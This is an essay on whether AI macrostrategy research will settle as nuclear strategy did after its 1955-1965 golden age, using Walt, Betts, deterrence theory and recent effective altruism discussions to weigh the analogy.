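# Will AI macrostrategy settle as nuclear strategy did? Structural differences between the two fields

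## Background: nuclear strategy from 1945 to 1966, and AI macrostrategy

Nuclear strategy is the study of how a state can gain an advantage from nuclear weapons, or from threatening to use them, without causing its own destruction. Civilians in the United States wrote most of its founding works in the twenty years after 1945, and scholars often call the most productive part of that period the golden age of nuclear strategy. AI macrostrategy is a younger and much smaller field. Its researchers study the highest-level questions about advanced artificial intelligence: which outcomes matter most, what threatens them, and where effort should go.

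Both fields formed around a technology whose worst effects lay in the future, and both drew people from many disciplines who had to reason with very little evidence. Some observers therefore expect AI macrostrategy to develop as nuclear strategy did, with a decade or so of large ideas followed by a long period of mostly refining them. Whether that expectation is sensible depends partly on what the nuclear strategists worked out and why they slowed down.

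### The strategists and their question

Until the Second World War, strategy was the field of professional officers and a few military and diplomatic historians. Civilians joined military planning in large numbers during that war, and the atomic bomb gave them a reason to stay. In 1946 the political scientist Bernard Brodie edited *The Absolute Weapon*, a set of essays that the reading guide Classics of Strategy still lists as a remarkable first attempt at the problem. His best-known claim from the period, cited in the Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, is that armed forces had existed to win wars and would now exist chiefly to avert them. In 1949 Brodie called for a science of strategy modeled on economics, since choosing between weapons on a limited budget is an economic problem. He got much of what he asked for, as the political scientist Richard Betts (1997) recounts in *Should Strategic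 Studies Survive?*, though he was not entirely pleased with the results.

Much of the work took place at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica that the US Air Force had set up. RAND recruited widely. According to Asterisk's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*, an invitation-only conference in New York in 1947 brought together Brodie, the anthropologist Margaret Mead, the economist Charles Hitch and a screenwriter. The leading figures of the next two decades were just as varied, and included the economist Thomas Schelling, the physicist Herman Kahn, the mathematician Albert Wohlstetter and the political scientist Henry Kissinger. In *The Renaissance of Security Studies*, the political scientist Stephen Walt (1991) attributes this variety to the field's youth, since older strategic thought was only partly relevant and there were few established scholars to keep newcomers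 out.

The strategists faced a question that Walt calls straightforward: how could states use weapons of mass destruction as instruments of policy, given the risks of any nuclear exchange? Nobody had evidence to answer it, because the only nuclear attacks in history had struck a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Alain Enthoven, a young Pentagon analyst, reportedly told an officer in a dispute over war plans, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." The strategists therefore relied on deduction and on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

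Walt gives the usual dates for the golden age, 1955 to 1965. *New Sources of Strategy* places it in the decade after Secretary of State John Foster Dulles's speech announcing a policy of massive retaliation, and *The Scientific Strategists Follow the Economists to an Intellectual Dead End* dates it from 1945 to 1961. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, on whom Walt relies for much of his account, ends his *Strategic Thought in America, 1952-1966* a year later than Walt. All of them place the end in the 1960s.

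### What they worked out

The strategists began from deterrence. In a definition that the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) published, one state deters another from military action by holding out the prospect that the losses might outweigh any possible gain. Rational deterrence theory predicts that a state will not attack if it expects to lose more from retaliation than it would gain from the attack. Let G be the gain from attacking, D the damage the victim could do in return, and p the attacker's estimate of the chance that the victim would retaliate. The attack is not worth making when p × D is greater than G. Nuclear weapons make D enormous, so even a modest p might seem enough to deter an attack. Many people in the 1950s concluded that once both sides had some bombs, peace would more or less maintain itself.

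Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, attacked that conclusion with an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, in which the Russians have ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans have ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere thought that even then only an insane adventurer would attack, because ten hydrogen bombs would do such terrible damage. Wohlstetter pointed out that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. The Russians could aim a thousand warheads at each bomber. Even if the Americans spread the bombers over ten sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the crater, Wohlstetter put the odds of one surviving at about one in a million, which would leave almost no threat of retaliation.

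A country therefore deters a surprise attack with the force that would survive it. Strategists came to call this a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with unacceptable force after absorbing a first attack. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a set of course notes, uses D1 for the damage a country could do by striking first and D2 for the damage it could still do after the enemy had struck. The D in the deterrence formula has to be D2, which is close to zero in Rovere's example even though D1 is large.

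Wohlstetter then listed six hurdles, all of which a retaliatory force must clear. It must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get through the air defences, and destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation. Popular beliefs about how American forces would do were often wrong. Many people thought that a third of the bombers of Strategic Air Command, the US nuclear bomber force, were in the air and ready for combat at all times. Testimony to Congress in 1956 implied that a bomber flew about 31 of the 732 hours in a month, or about four percent of the time, even counting planes without bombs on board.

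If a country could lose its whole force to a surprise attack, it has a reason to shoot early in a crisis, and its enemy, knowing this, has a reason to shoot even earlier. If both countries have a secure second strike, neither gains by going first, so both can wait. The strategists called such a balance stable. It requires each side to leave its own population open to destruction.

Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense* recounts how Glenn Kent, then a brigadier general, spent most of a year studying for the Pentagon how the United States might limit the damage from a Soviet attack. He considered offensive weapons, air and missile defences, warning systems and fallout shelters. His main finding was that the Soviet Union could cancel any such investment more cheaply by making its attack larger. American policy then moved away from limiting damage and towards a secure second strike. The course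 notes date mutual deterrence, with a secure second strike on both sides, from about 1968. If that is right, strategists had finished the theory of the stable balance a few years before the balance existed.

That leaves p, the chance that a threat is real. A country is hard to believe when it threatens to start a war that would destroy it too. Schelling argued that a state can instead take steps in a crisis that raise the chance of events getting out of hand. The government less willing to run that risk will then back down. Walt traces this "manipulation of risk" to game theory. The work on stability, by contrast, grew out of an empirical study that Wohlstetter and his colleagues did at RAND in the early 1950s of how vulnerable American bomber bases were.

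Arms control was the other lasting product of these years. Enemies who both fear a war that neither intends can cooperate to make it less likely, for instance by limiting the weapons most useful for striking first. Schelling and Morton Halperin published a book on the subject in 1961, and several other strategists published theirs at about the same time.

### Why the golden age ended

By the mid-1960s, in Walt's account, the research programme had reached "something of a dead end", with the central questions of rational deterrence theory "well understood if not yet fully resolved". The hardest remaining problem concerned allies. The United States had promised to protect Western Europe against a non-nuclear Soviet invasion, and it relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first. To make that threat credible to the Soviet Union, the United States arguably needed some ability to strike first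 and come out of it in tolerable shape. But according to the theory of stability, such an ability makes war more likely. Following Trachtenberg, Walt says that this tradeoff seemed impossible to resolve within the existing framework.

Walt's other causes have little to do with the ideas. The first generation trained few doctoral students. Wohlstetter at the University of Chicago and William Kaufmann at MIT had protégés, but most of them became consultants or officials, which left few people to carry on the work in universities. The Vietnam War cast doubt on some of the strategists' techniques and made the study of military affairs unfashionable on campus. Walt finds this ironic, since the dispute over the war was about security. Detente, the easing of relations between Washington and Moscow, then made war seem a less pressing subject, and scholars turned to international economics.

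Betts gives a similar account. Brodie left RAND in 1966, appalled at how little diplomatic and military history his economist colleagues knew. RAND became more of a bureaucratic contractor, and by the 1970s economists had almost vanished from the academic study of military affairs. For about a decade after the late 1960s, universities produced little serious work on the subject apart from studies of arms control.

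### Settling by answer, by stalemate and by neglect

A field settles when its central questions stop changing and new work refines known positions. The opposite is churn, in which new findings or events keep overturning researchers' earlier conclusions or making them irrelevant.

A field can settle in at least three ways. It settles by answer when researchers find answers that hold up, by stalemate when their methods cannot resolve a question and they keep restating the known positions, and by neglect when people stop working on the questions because money, students or public attention has gone elsewhere. These look much the same from the outside because new ideas stop appearing in each case, but they differ in what would restart the field. A new method can break a stalemate, and new money or a new scare can end neglect, but a good answer should still hold up after any of these.

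Walt's causes produced all of these at once. The shortage of doctoral students, the Vietnam War and detente led to neglect. The dead end was a mixture, because the distinction between striking first and striking second is about as close to a permanent answer as the field has come, while the problem of protecting allies remained a stalemate. Betts reports that decades of theorising never found a consistently rational way to make a nuclear first strike unthinkable between the superpowers yet believable in defence of Western Europe.

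Walt does not say how much each cause contributed, but the field's revival in the mid-1970s gives some indication. The Vietnam War was over, the Ford Foundation paid for several university centres, and a new journal, *International Security*, started in 1976. The collapse of detente then brought more interest and money. Between 1980 and 1990 the international security section of the main American scholarly association for international studies grew from 316 members to 683. A field that had simply run out of questions would not have recovered like this, so neglect must explain a good part of the quiet years.

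The revival was less original in theory than the first cycle, however. Betts writes that ideas in the first cycle revolved around basic concepts such as deterrence, stability and credibility, while the debate in the second was about "variations on old themes". In 1989 the historian Lawrence Freedman still wrote of "the intellectual exhaustion of nuclear strategy", a phrase that opens the discussion in *Casting the Atomic Canon*. The claim that nuclear strategy settled is therefore fair at the level of concepts.

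The factual assumptions behind the concepts held up less well. Once scholars could read declassified documents, they found that American war plans had never stopped targeting Soviet weapons, a practice that mainstream theory had rejected as destabilising. Studies of command and control suggested that civilian leaders had limited knowledge of nuclear operations and limited power over them, whereas the early theory had assumed that forces would obey. Psychologists and historians also questioned whether governments in a crisis calculate in the way the theory requires. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) accepts the theory's main insight, that few if any political aims are worth a thermonuclear war, but argues that the theory fails to predict or explain important parts of American nuclear policy. Some of these errors went unnoticed for ten years or more because hardly anyone was looking for them. Describing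 nuclear strategy as a field that found its answers and stopped leaves out this later work.

### AI macrostrategy

The term macrostrategy comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute, the research group he led at the University of Oxford until it closed. EA Forum's *Macrostrategy*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, describes the field as the study of how people's actions today could affect humanity's distant future, which covers much more than AI. The field's basic concepts include existential risk, a threat that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and the crucial consideration, a fact or argument that would reverse or greatly change a judgement about what to do. For example, someone might work for years to speed up a useful technology and then realise that the same work brings a dangerous one closer. If the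 harm outweighs the benefit, the project was a mistake.

AI has since become central to macrostrategy. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, about systems that would exceed humans in nearly all intellectual work, is one of the influential older texts. The careers charity 80,000 Hours says in *Macrostrategy research* that it is becoming hard to do serious work of this kind without paying some attention to AI. It also admits that the field has no agreed name, and many of the organisations on its list do not use the word "macrostrategy".

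In 2026 the clearest example of an organisation devoted to AI macrostrategy is Forethought, a research group that studies the full range of problems very rapid AI progress would bring. The AI Futures Project writes detailed forecasts, and ACS Research looks for neglected risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk does some macrostrategy too, as do a few groups that mainly work on technical safety or grantmaking. 80,000 Hours thinks that probably only dozens of people do dedicated research of this kind. They are also further from decision-makers than the RAND analysts, who worked for the Air Force on its own problems. Macrostrategists sometimes reach officials. Toby Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute, for example, advised the office of the UN Secretary-General after he wrote a book on existential risk. But most macrostrategy topics are several steps away from anything a government could act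 on.

One question in AI macrostrategy is how an intelligence explosion would unfold. In such a period, AI systems would do much of the research that improves AI, and progress would speed up sharply as a result. The AI Futures Project tried to work this through in detail in its scenario *AI 2027*. The answer affects almost every other question in the field, because it determines how much time people will have to prepare and which preparations are worth starting now.

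Another question is whether to focus on avoiding disaster or on making the future better if we avoid it. Bostrom argued in a 2013 paper for putting existential risks first. Forethought's *Better Futures* series takes up the other side, and examines what a really good future after the arrival of advanced AI would look like and what anyone can do today to make it more likely. The disagreement is partly about ethics, so technical evidence alone will not resolve it.

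A third question is which dangers people have overlooked. The early work concentrated on misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Researchers at ACS Research have since described "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over their societies without any dramatic seizure of power, as AI systems take over the work that used to require them. Others have worked on the concentration of power among a few people and on the moral status of AI systems.

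The main difficulty in AI macrostrategy, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, is that its conclusions are hard to check because the AI systems and political dynamics it studies often do not exist yet. Nuclear strategists had never seen a nuclear war between two nuclear powers, but the weapons existed, and Wohlstetter could count airfields, look up flying hours and estimate missile accuracy.

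## The case that AI macrostrategy will settle, and how to test it

AI macrostrategists have fewer facts to work with than Wohlstetter had, but the two fields otherwise look alike. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, experts and government officials regularly compare the birth of nuclear weapons with the possible arrival of superintelligence. They usually want lessons for policy. The claim that research on AI strategy will follow the same course as research on nuclear strategy is much rarer in print, and nobody seems to have published a full argument for it. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction, made as strong as possible, and not the work of any particular author.

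### The argument

1. Nuclear weapons were a new technology with extreme stakes, and there was almost no direct evidence about how a war between two nuclear powers would go.
2. A small group of generalists took up the resulting questions, worked out the main concepts in about ten years, and left mostly refinement to the people who came later.
3. The field slowed because of the kind of problem it faced. When a problem is new and evidence is scarce, a few able people can find the most important ideas by reasoning. After that there is little left to find until new evidence arrives.
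4. Advanced AI is also a new technology with extreme stakes and little direct evidence, and a small group of generalists has been reasoning about it in much the same way.
5. That group has already found most of the basic concepts.

Conclusion: AI macrostrategy will probably settle soon.

The argument's history is roughly the one Walt and Betts tell. Its description of AI macrostrategy is also fair as far as it goes, since the field has only dozens of dedicated researchers, from many disciplines. The two fields even share an institution, RAND. RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* describes an initiative that began in December 2023 and brings together technologists, strategists, diplomats, economists and philosophers. They ask how the US government should respond to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or replace people in most intellectual work. RAND places the initiative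 in its own tradition of debate and disagreement.

The argument depends mostly on its claim about why nuclear strategy slowed. If the reasons were local, such as a war that made the subject unpopular on campus, the field's burst of ideas and later lull give us no reason to expect the same in another field unless it meets the same troubles.

A simple model illustrates the causal claim. Suppose a new field has N basic ideas to find, and each year researchers find a fraction h of those that remain. In year t they find hN(1 − h)^(t−1) ideas. If there are 20 ideas and researchers find a fifth of the remainder each year, they find four in the first year and about one every two years by the tenth. By then they have found nearly 18 of the 20. This field settles by answer, because researchers run out of ideas to find.

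Now suppose the technology keeps changing, adding two new basic ideas to the stock each year. Researchers again find four in the first year, but the yearly number falls only to about 2.3 by the tenth year and never drops below two. If the changes also make some older ideas irrelevant, new ideas keep replacing old ones.

These numbers are invented, but in both versions we should expect a slowdown after the first few years. Evidence that AI macrostrategy now produces fewer big ideas than it did at the start therefore only weakly supports the argument. The support would be strong if the flow of ideas had nearly stopped while the technology was still changing quickly.

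### Whether the field is already slowing

Most of the evidence for a slowdown comes from people inside the field judging their own work. In 2020 a user of the effective altruism movement's discussion site asked what major new insights research on macrostrategy and global priorities had produced since 2015. Insights had to be new to everyone, not just to the movement. The user gave three examples from before 2015 to show how high the bar for "major" was: longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority; the claim that human activity is more likely than nature to cause our extinction; and the claim that AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, with results that might be far from ideal if nobody tried to steer them.

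One respondent thought there had been no new major insights by that standard, but that the field had still made significant progress, mostly through smaller insights and through refining and spreading existing ideas. His examples included work on patient longtermism, the proposal to save resources now and spend them on the long-term future later. Economists and bloggers had discussed versions of this idea for years, and he suggested that Benjamin Franklin had practised it in 1790.

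A grantmaker at the foundation Open Philanthropy gave a similar answer. She wrote that early arguments in the movement caused large swings in opinion about which causes to prioritise, probably because the question was new and the easiest ideas had not yet been found. She did not expect later progress to cause such swings very often. She listed useful work since 2015 on when advanced AI might arrive, how quickly it might then improve, and how things might go with many competing AI systems instead of one. None of this work had given definitive answers, but she thought the progress had probably been pretty good considering how little anyone had invested in the research.

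These answers fit the first half of the reconstructed argument well, since they describe a burst of large ideas followed by refinement. But the question set a severe test. As several people told the participant who asked it, in most fields you can find an earlier, vaguer version of almost any idea. Nuclear strategy would not do well on this test either. Brodie's claim about averting wars dates from 1946, so by a strict rule of first mention, deterrence would not count as a golden-age idea. The golden age's achievement was largely to work out what deterrence required. If that is enough for a golden age, some of the "refinement" in macrostrategy since 2015 may deserve more credit than it got in the discussion.

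The discussion covered longtermism at large, including ethics, philanthropy and the welfare of wild animals, and much of the evidence for a slowdown came from those parts. The evidence on AI suggested no such slowdown. The person who saw no new major insights made a partial exception for AI, because views about it had become far more varied than in 2015, when the dominant picture was of a single superintelligent system that takes over quickly because its makers gave it the wrong goals. He thought this change was big enough to count as major, although it was not a single insight and some of the criticisms behind it were older. The participant who had asked the question also named the wider range of AI worries as one of three main developments since 2015.

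A later post on the same site asked more directly whether longtermist ideas were getting harder to find. Its author went through *Essays on Longtermism*, an academic collection of about thirty essays, while imagining being a junior adviser to the head of a large organisation sympathetic to longtermism, looking for new ideas that could significantly change what the organisation does. The author read some of every essay and all of a few, and found surprisingly few such ideas. Some essays restated well-known ideas, some began from moral or factual assumptions the author did not share, and others were interesting but had little bearing on practical decisions. An essay on whether we live at an unusually influential moment in history came closest to offering an idea of the kind the adviser would need.

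The author considered three explanations. The collection may have been meant to make longtermism respectable in universities rather than to present original ideas. Academics may publish slowly, after the same ideas have appeared in blog posts and working papers. Or new ideas may have become scarce because early researchers found the easy ones. The author thought the first explanation was the best and the second also explained a lot, but considered the collection fairly weak evidence for the third. A proper test would compare a larger body of writing over time. One commenter agreed that longtermist ideas were harder to find than in about 2017, but had thought so before the collection came out, and it barely changed their view.

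The post is even weaker evidence about AI macrostrategy. Judging by their titles, only two of the essays are mainly about AI, and the author commented on neither, which probably means the author counted them among the restated ideas. The author found little new in academic longtermism, but the post's list of ideas that would have passed the test includes the subject of Forethought's *Better Futures*, which 80,000 Hours counts as recent AI macrostrategy.

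### The view that only implementation remains

A field can also settle because the people in it decide that they know enough. Some people who work on AI risk now say that the big ideas are familiar and the job is to carry them out. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky said that work on AI safety had for years mostly meant theorising or trying to persuade others that there was a problem, with little feedback. Now, he said, there were plenty of well-defined projects in which you can tell whether you have succeeded, and he named 39 that he would like to see happen. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at the AI company Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a stake in the idea that such companies have useful safety work to offer.

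He was talking mainly about safety projects, and he did not claim that the strategic questions were closed. In the same interview he argued against the common view that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would rather slow down but races because the others do. Karnofsky thinks too many of the companies do not want to slow down at all, because they either do not believe in the risks or do not care about them. If he is right, one responsible company achieves little by dropping out of the race, but if his critics are right, its decision to race is part of the problem. The two sides have not yet agreed on what game the companies are playing, whereas nuclear strategists had largely agreed on the game they were studying by the mid-1960s.

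Forethought has also moved towards practical work. Its *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes organisations that someone could set up now, such as an independent body to test AI systems for good character traits, including honesty and a sense of when to refuse a request. But Forethought is very interested in automating macrostrategy, and it would have little reason to be if it thought the research was nearly complete.

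William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of Forethought, gives the clearest account of the attitude in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), and he rejects it. He writes that very few people in the effective altruism movement are still trying to work out which new problems deserve attention, because most are busy with the problems they already have. Yet he thinks many areas are full of unanswered questions, including the rights of AI systems, coups that a few people could carry out with AI, the effect of AI persuasion on public reasoning, and who should govern space. These areas remind him of the state of research on AI takeover and engineered pandemics in about 2014.

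That date falls at the end of the period described as the productive one in the 2020 discussion. If the comparison is sound, AI macrostrategy may be near the start of a second burst of ideas. MacAskill has built an organisation around these areas and naturally thinks they are promising, so his list is better evidence that open questions remain than that their answers will matter as much as the early ones did.

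His explanation of why so few people work on them is useful whether or not he is right about that. Some companies can pay a new technical safety researcher around a million dollars a year, including shares, and fellowships train people for the work. He thinks many of the newer areas have almost no trained people. This resembles one of Walt's causes, the drift of the second generation of nuclear strategists from universities into consulting and government, and it means a field can lose people while its questions are still open.

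Other evidence suggests that the AI field has not settled, though it needs careful interpretation. In Forethought's launch announcement, its founders wrote that they did not yet understand well what the transition to a world with superintelligent systems might look like, or how to get through it. A new research group has good reason to say this, but few nuclear strategists could have said it about deterrence in 1966. 80,000 Hours reports that people now actively work on a much wider range of AI risks than misalignment, and partly credits macrostrategy research for this. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the debates as polarised and aims to turn them towards concrete strategies.

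Polarisation is ambiguous evidence, because a field can settle into a stalemate between opposing camps, as nuclear strategy did over the protection of allies. To tell whether AI strategy has settled in this way, we would need to know whether its camps are repeating the same arguments or finding new things to argue about. The growing list of risks suggests that, so far, they are finding new things.

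### What an analogy has to share with its source

People who reject comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons usually point to how different the technologies are. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the best available survey of that dispute. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works that draw on the nuclear case to advise on AI, and reviewed 43. She found that they dealt with four problems: how governments first respond to a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. None of them used the nuclear case to predict how research on AI strategy would develop.

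The works she reviewed, and the critics she cites, name many differences between the two domains:

- Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy.
- AI is software, which is harder to detect and count than uranium or missiles.
- Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on.
- AI progresses faster, and its course is less certain.
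- There is no agreement about the risks of AI comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima.

Hatz accepts these differences but denies that they make the analogy useless. Her main finding is that people who draw the analogy use it in ways that do not need the two domains to be closely alike. They use concepts and theories from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence and stability, to describe competition over AI more exactly. They also look for warnings in nuclear history. Toby Ord, for instance, showed that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they reach powerful AI, on the assumption that secrecy will keep their rivals behind. Finally, they use the history to make bold proposals respectable. In the 1940s American officials seriously proposed that an international body should own all dangerous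 nuclear activities, so an equally ambitious plan for AI cannot be dismissed merely because it sounds extreme.

Many authors have considered an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and most have found it a poor fit, partly because AI software is harder to monitor than nuclear material. Hatz counts discovering this difference as a useful lesson in itself.

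This defence works for borrowing concepts, but it doesn't support a forecast that AI macrostrategy will settle. We can test a borrowed concept directly on the new case, even if that case is unlike the nuclear one. To apply second-strike capability to AI, for example, we can ask whether a country attacked by a rival's AI systems could still retaliate. The answer depends on present computers, weapons and people, not on where Wohlstetter got the idea.

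We cannot check today whether AI macrostrategy will have gone quiet by 2040. The reason to expect it is that nuclear strategy went quiet, but that is a reason only if the same causes are at work in AI. The differences between the fields that made the analogy instructive for Hatz et al. therefore count against this forecast.

The forecast does not require the two fields to be alike in every way, though. Some of the differences on the list may have nothing to do with why nuclear strategists ran out of new ideas. For example, AI treaties are harder to verify because AI is software, but Walt and Betts do not suggest that nuclear strategists slowed down because missiles are physical objects.

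Early works in Hatz's collection mostly took their precedents from the 1940s, when scientists were giving the first warnings and governments were making their first attempts at control. More recent works draw on later treaties, inspections and regulation. Hatz suggests that AI is moving so quickly that the most relevant nuclear precedent may change faster than researchers can study it. The collection has only 43 works, so this shift is more an impression than a measured trend, but it is a small example of the churn that an opponent of the settling argument would predict for the whole field.

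### Four questions for each difference

Three of the differences that matter for the forecast appear on the list above: the speed of the technology, the number and kind of actors, and the lack of agreement about the danger. A fourth has no counterpart there, which is that AI systems may take part in the reasoning about AI strategy. To judge whether any of these would stop AI macrostrategy from settling, we can put four questions to it:

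1. Did the condition hold in the nuclear case?
2. Did it help to cause the settling?
3. Is it absent in AI?
4. Would its absence delay settling, prevent it, or speed it up?

A difference between the two fields gives us a reason to expect another outcome for AI macrostrategy only if it is a condition that helped nuclear strategy settle and is missing in AI. For example, the objection that AI changes quickly and nuclear weapons did not depends on nuclear weapons having changed slowly in the 1950s, which a historian would want to check. The difference doesn't exist if they changed quickly, and it is irrelevant if their slow pace did not help the field settle.

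The last question is included because a missing cause can have more than one effect. If the technology keeps changing for another ten years, the field may settle ten years later, or never if the changes don't stop. Some differences might make the field settle sooner. For example, 80,000 Hours reports the view that people should leave the more speculative questions until AI tools can help with them. If enough researchers took this advice, work in the field could largely stop before anyone had answered much.

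The questions can be applied to one of Walt's causes, the shortage of successors. Walt attributes the decline of nuclear strategy partly to how few people trained to replace its first generation. AI macrostrategy seems to have the same shortage. 80,000 Hours describes a handful of very small organisations that hire selectively, and warns that doctoral students may struggle to find an adviser willing to support unusual ideas. The Global Priorities Institute, which published a research agenda in this area in 2024, has closed, as has Bostrom's institute. Some fellowships exist, including one with places for AI macrostrategy, but so far they have not produced anything like an academic discipline. On this point, the similarity between the two fields counts in favour of settling.

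Detente helped to take funds and attention away from nuclear strategy, but MacAskill expects the rising value of AI companies to bring billions of dollars in new donations from people who own shares in them. He also thinks knowledge of how to spend the money well is scarcer than the money itself. AI macrostrategy may therefore have plenty of funding and still be short of people with the time and inclination to think about its basic questions.

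Of the four questions, the one about causes affects the result most. If the golden age ended because strategists had answered what they could with the methods they had, then it matters a great deal that AI keeps changing and that its risks are in dispute, because both would keep producing new questions. If it ended mainly because people left, universities lost interest and the public stopped worrying, then nuclear strategists stopped with questions still open, and AI macrostrategists could do the same, however many questions remained.

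The more we attribute nuclear strategy's quiet to neglect, the less the structural differences between the two fields count against the forecast that AI macrostrategy will settle. But neglect also weakens the argument for the forecast. If nuclear strategy went quiet because of Vietnam, detente and a shortage of students, the claim that such fields naturally run out of ideas loses its best example. The nuclear case then supports only a more modest warning that a field can go quiet for reasons unrelated to whether its work is finished.

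The nuclear revival of the later 1970s and the 1980s does not show which of these readings is right, because it brought back people and money but few new basic concepts. Historians cannot rerun the 1960s without the Vietnam War to see how much each cause contributed. Hatz notes that, in the literature she reviews, scholars who draw lessons from the early nuclear years admit they are reasoning from a single case.

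## Whether the technology stands still

The history of nuclear weapons after 1945 only partly supports a common reason for doubting that AI macrostrategy will settle. The doubters say that AI systems change every few months, while nuclear strategists studied a weapon that stayed much the same for decades. If so, the strategists could work through their questions once, but AI researchers will have to keep starting again.

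### What the hydrogen bomb fixed

The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, equivalent to roughly 15,000 tons of TNT. In November 1952 the United States tested its largest pure fission bomb, at about 500 kilotons, and its first full-scale hydrogen device, at about 10 megatons, or 10 million tons. The hydrogen device was far too bulky to use as a weapon, but the Castle Bravo test of March 1954 used a more practical design and reached about 15 megatons. Yields had grown a thousandfold in less than nine years.

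Blast damage grows more slowly than yield. The distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure rises with the cube root of the yield, so a thousandfold increase multiplies that distance by ten and the devastated area by a hundred. An increase of that size is enough for one bomb to wreck most of a large city. A further tenfold increase would mostly flatten more suburbs and farmland.

Brodie had seen the main implication in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. If 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy the economy of either of two enemies, he argued in *The Absolute Weapon*, it would matter little that one had 6,000 and the other 2,000. Having three times as many tanks or ships had usually been a great advantage, because armies and navies use those weapons against each other. Cities are limited in number, and once a country can destroy all of them it has little use for more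 bombs. The hydrogen bomb strengthened Brodie's argument by cutting the number required from thousands to hundreds.

Pentagon analysts under Enthoven later quantified this. They estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union would kill about 30 percent of its people and destroy 76 percent of its industry. With 800 warheads, deaths would rise to 39 percent, tens of millions more people, but the loss of industry only to 77 percent. It is hard to imagine a government that would risk the first attack but be deterred by the second.

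Once the damage done in retaliation, D in the deterrence formula, is far larger than anything an attacker could gain, increasing it further does not change the result. The result can still change with p, the chance of retaliation, and with whether the retaliating force survives. Scholars call this view the nuclear revolution. *Rethinking the Bomb* summarises it as the claim that a handful of survivable weapons makes an attack on a country very unlikely, and that having more of them than one's rival is pointless. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought American estimates of what deterrence required were "absurdly high".

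### What kept changing after 1954

Almost everything else about nuclear weapons changed. The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in 1957, and such missiles cut the warning of an attack from hours to about half an hour. American submarines began patrolling with nuclear missiles in 1960. In 1970 the United States deployed a missile that could send three warheads to separate targets. Both superpowers worked on missile defences and agreed in 1972 to limit them. Missiles became much more accurate, which mattered more than further growth in yield.

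Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable, C, which is the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads land. Let R be the distance at which the explosion would still destroy the target, such as a missile in a concrete silo. A standard approximation gives the chance that one warhead destroys it:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

If a warhead's lethal radius R equals its median miss distance C, the probability P that it destroys its target is 50 percent. If engineers then halve the miss distance, R/C becomes 2 and P rises to about 94 percent. Getting the same result with a bigger bomb would take eight times the yield, because R would have to double and it grows with the cube root of yield. Against a city neither improvement makes much difference, because R is already many times larger than C.

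An invented example shows what this did to the balance. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, with one warhead per missile and a 50 percent chance of destroying a silo. A country that fires all its missiles destroys 500 of the enemy's and has none left, while its victim can retaliate with 500. If each missile instead carries three warheads and the miss distance is halved, the attacker can aim two warheads at every silo using only 667 missiles. Each silo then has about a 0.4 percent chance of surviving, so the victim is left with about four missiles and the attacker with 333. The yield of each warhead has not changed, so the attacker's gain comes entirely from accuracy and the number of warheads. A real attack would destroy fewer silos, because some missiles fail and one explosion can disable the next warhead to arrive.

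The United States pursued these improvements. According to *Rethinking the Bomb*, it accepted numerical equality with the Soviet Union only reluctantly, around 1970, and then sought an advantage in quality. It built the MX and Pershing II missiles, the submarine-launched Trident D-5 and cruise missiles, and spent heavily on missile defence and on ways to find Soviet submarines and mobile missiles. A government convinced that superiority was meaningless would have had little reason to do this. Soviet leaders took the effort seriously enough to doubt that they could keep a secure second strike indefinitely.

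The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press continued the argument after the Cold War. In 2006 they modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and concluded that it would have a good chance of destroying all of Russia's bomber bases, missile submarines and intercontinental missiles. Attacks aimed at an enemy's weapons instead of its cities are called counterforce. In 2017 they added that better sensors were exposing mobile and hidden forces too. One objection to the 2006 model is that it depends heavily on surprise, and a president would have to be confident of destroying every submarine, since one could carry enough warheads to ruin dozens of cities.

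The objection saves the central claim of the nuclear revolution. Both superpowers' societies have been vulnerable to destruction since the 1960s, and no improvement in weapons has allowed either government to expect to win a war with tolerable losses. But the underlying facts kept changing, including how many weapons would survive an attack, how much warning there would be, and whether one side might come to believe it could escape that vulnerability.

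These changes gave strategists plenty of work but few new ideas. An analyst in 1985 who asked whether Soviet missiles could destroy American silos was asking Wohlstetter's question with new numbers. Betts's phrase "variations on old themes" describes this kind of work. Missiles arrived in the middle of the golden age, so strategists developed their main concepts while the technology was changing fast.

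Nuclear strategy settled partly because one fact that its main conclusions rested on had stopped changing. A near-perfect missile defence would have removed that fact and reopened the field, however fast or slowly other technology changed. The usual objection to the settling forecast therefore needs correcting where it attributes the settling to technology that stood still.

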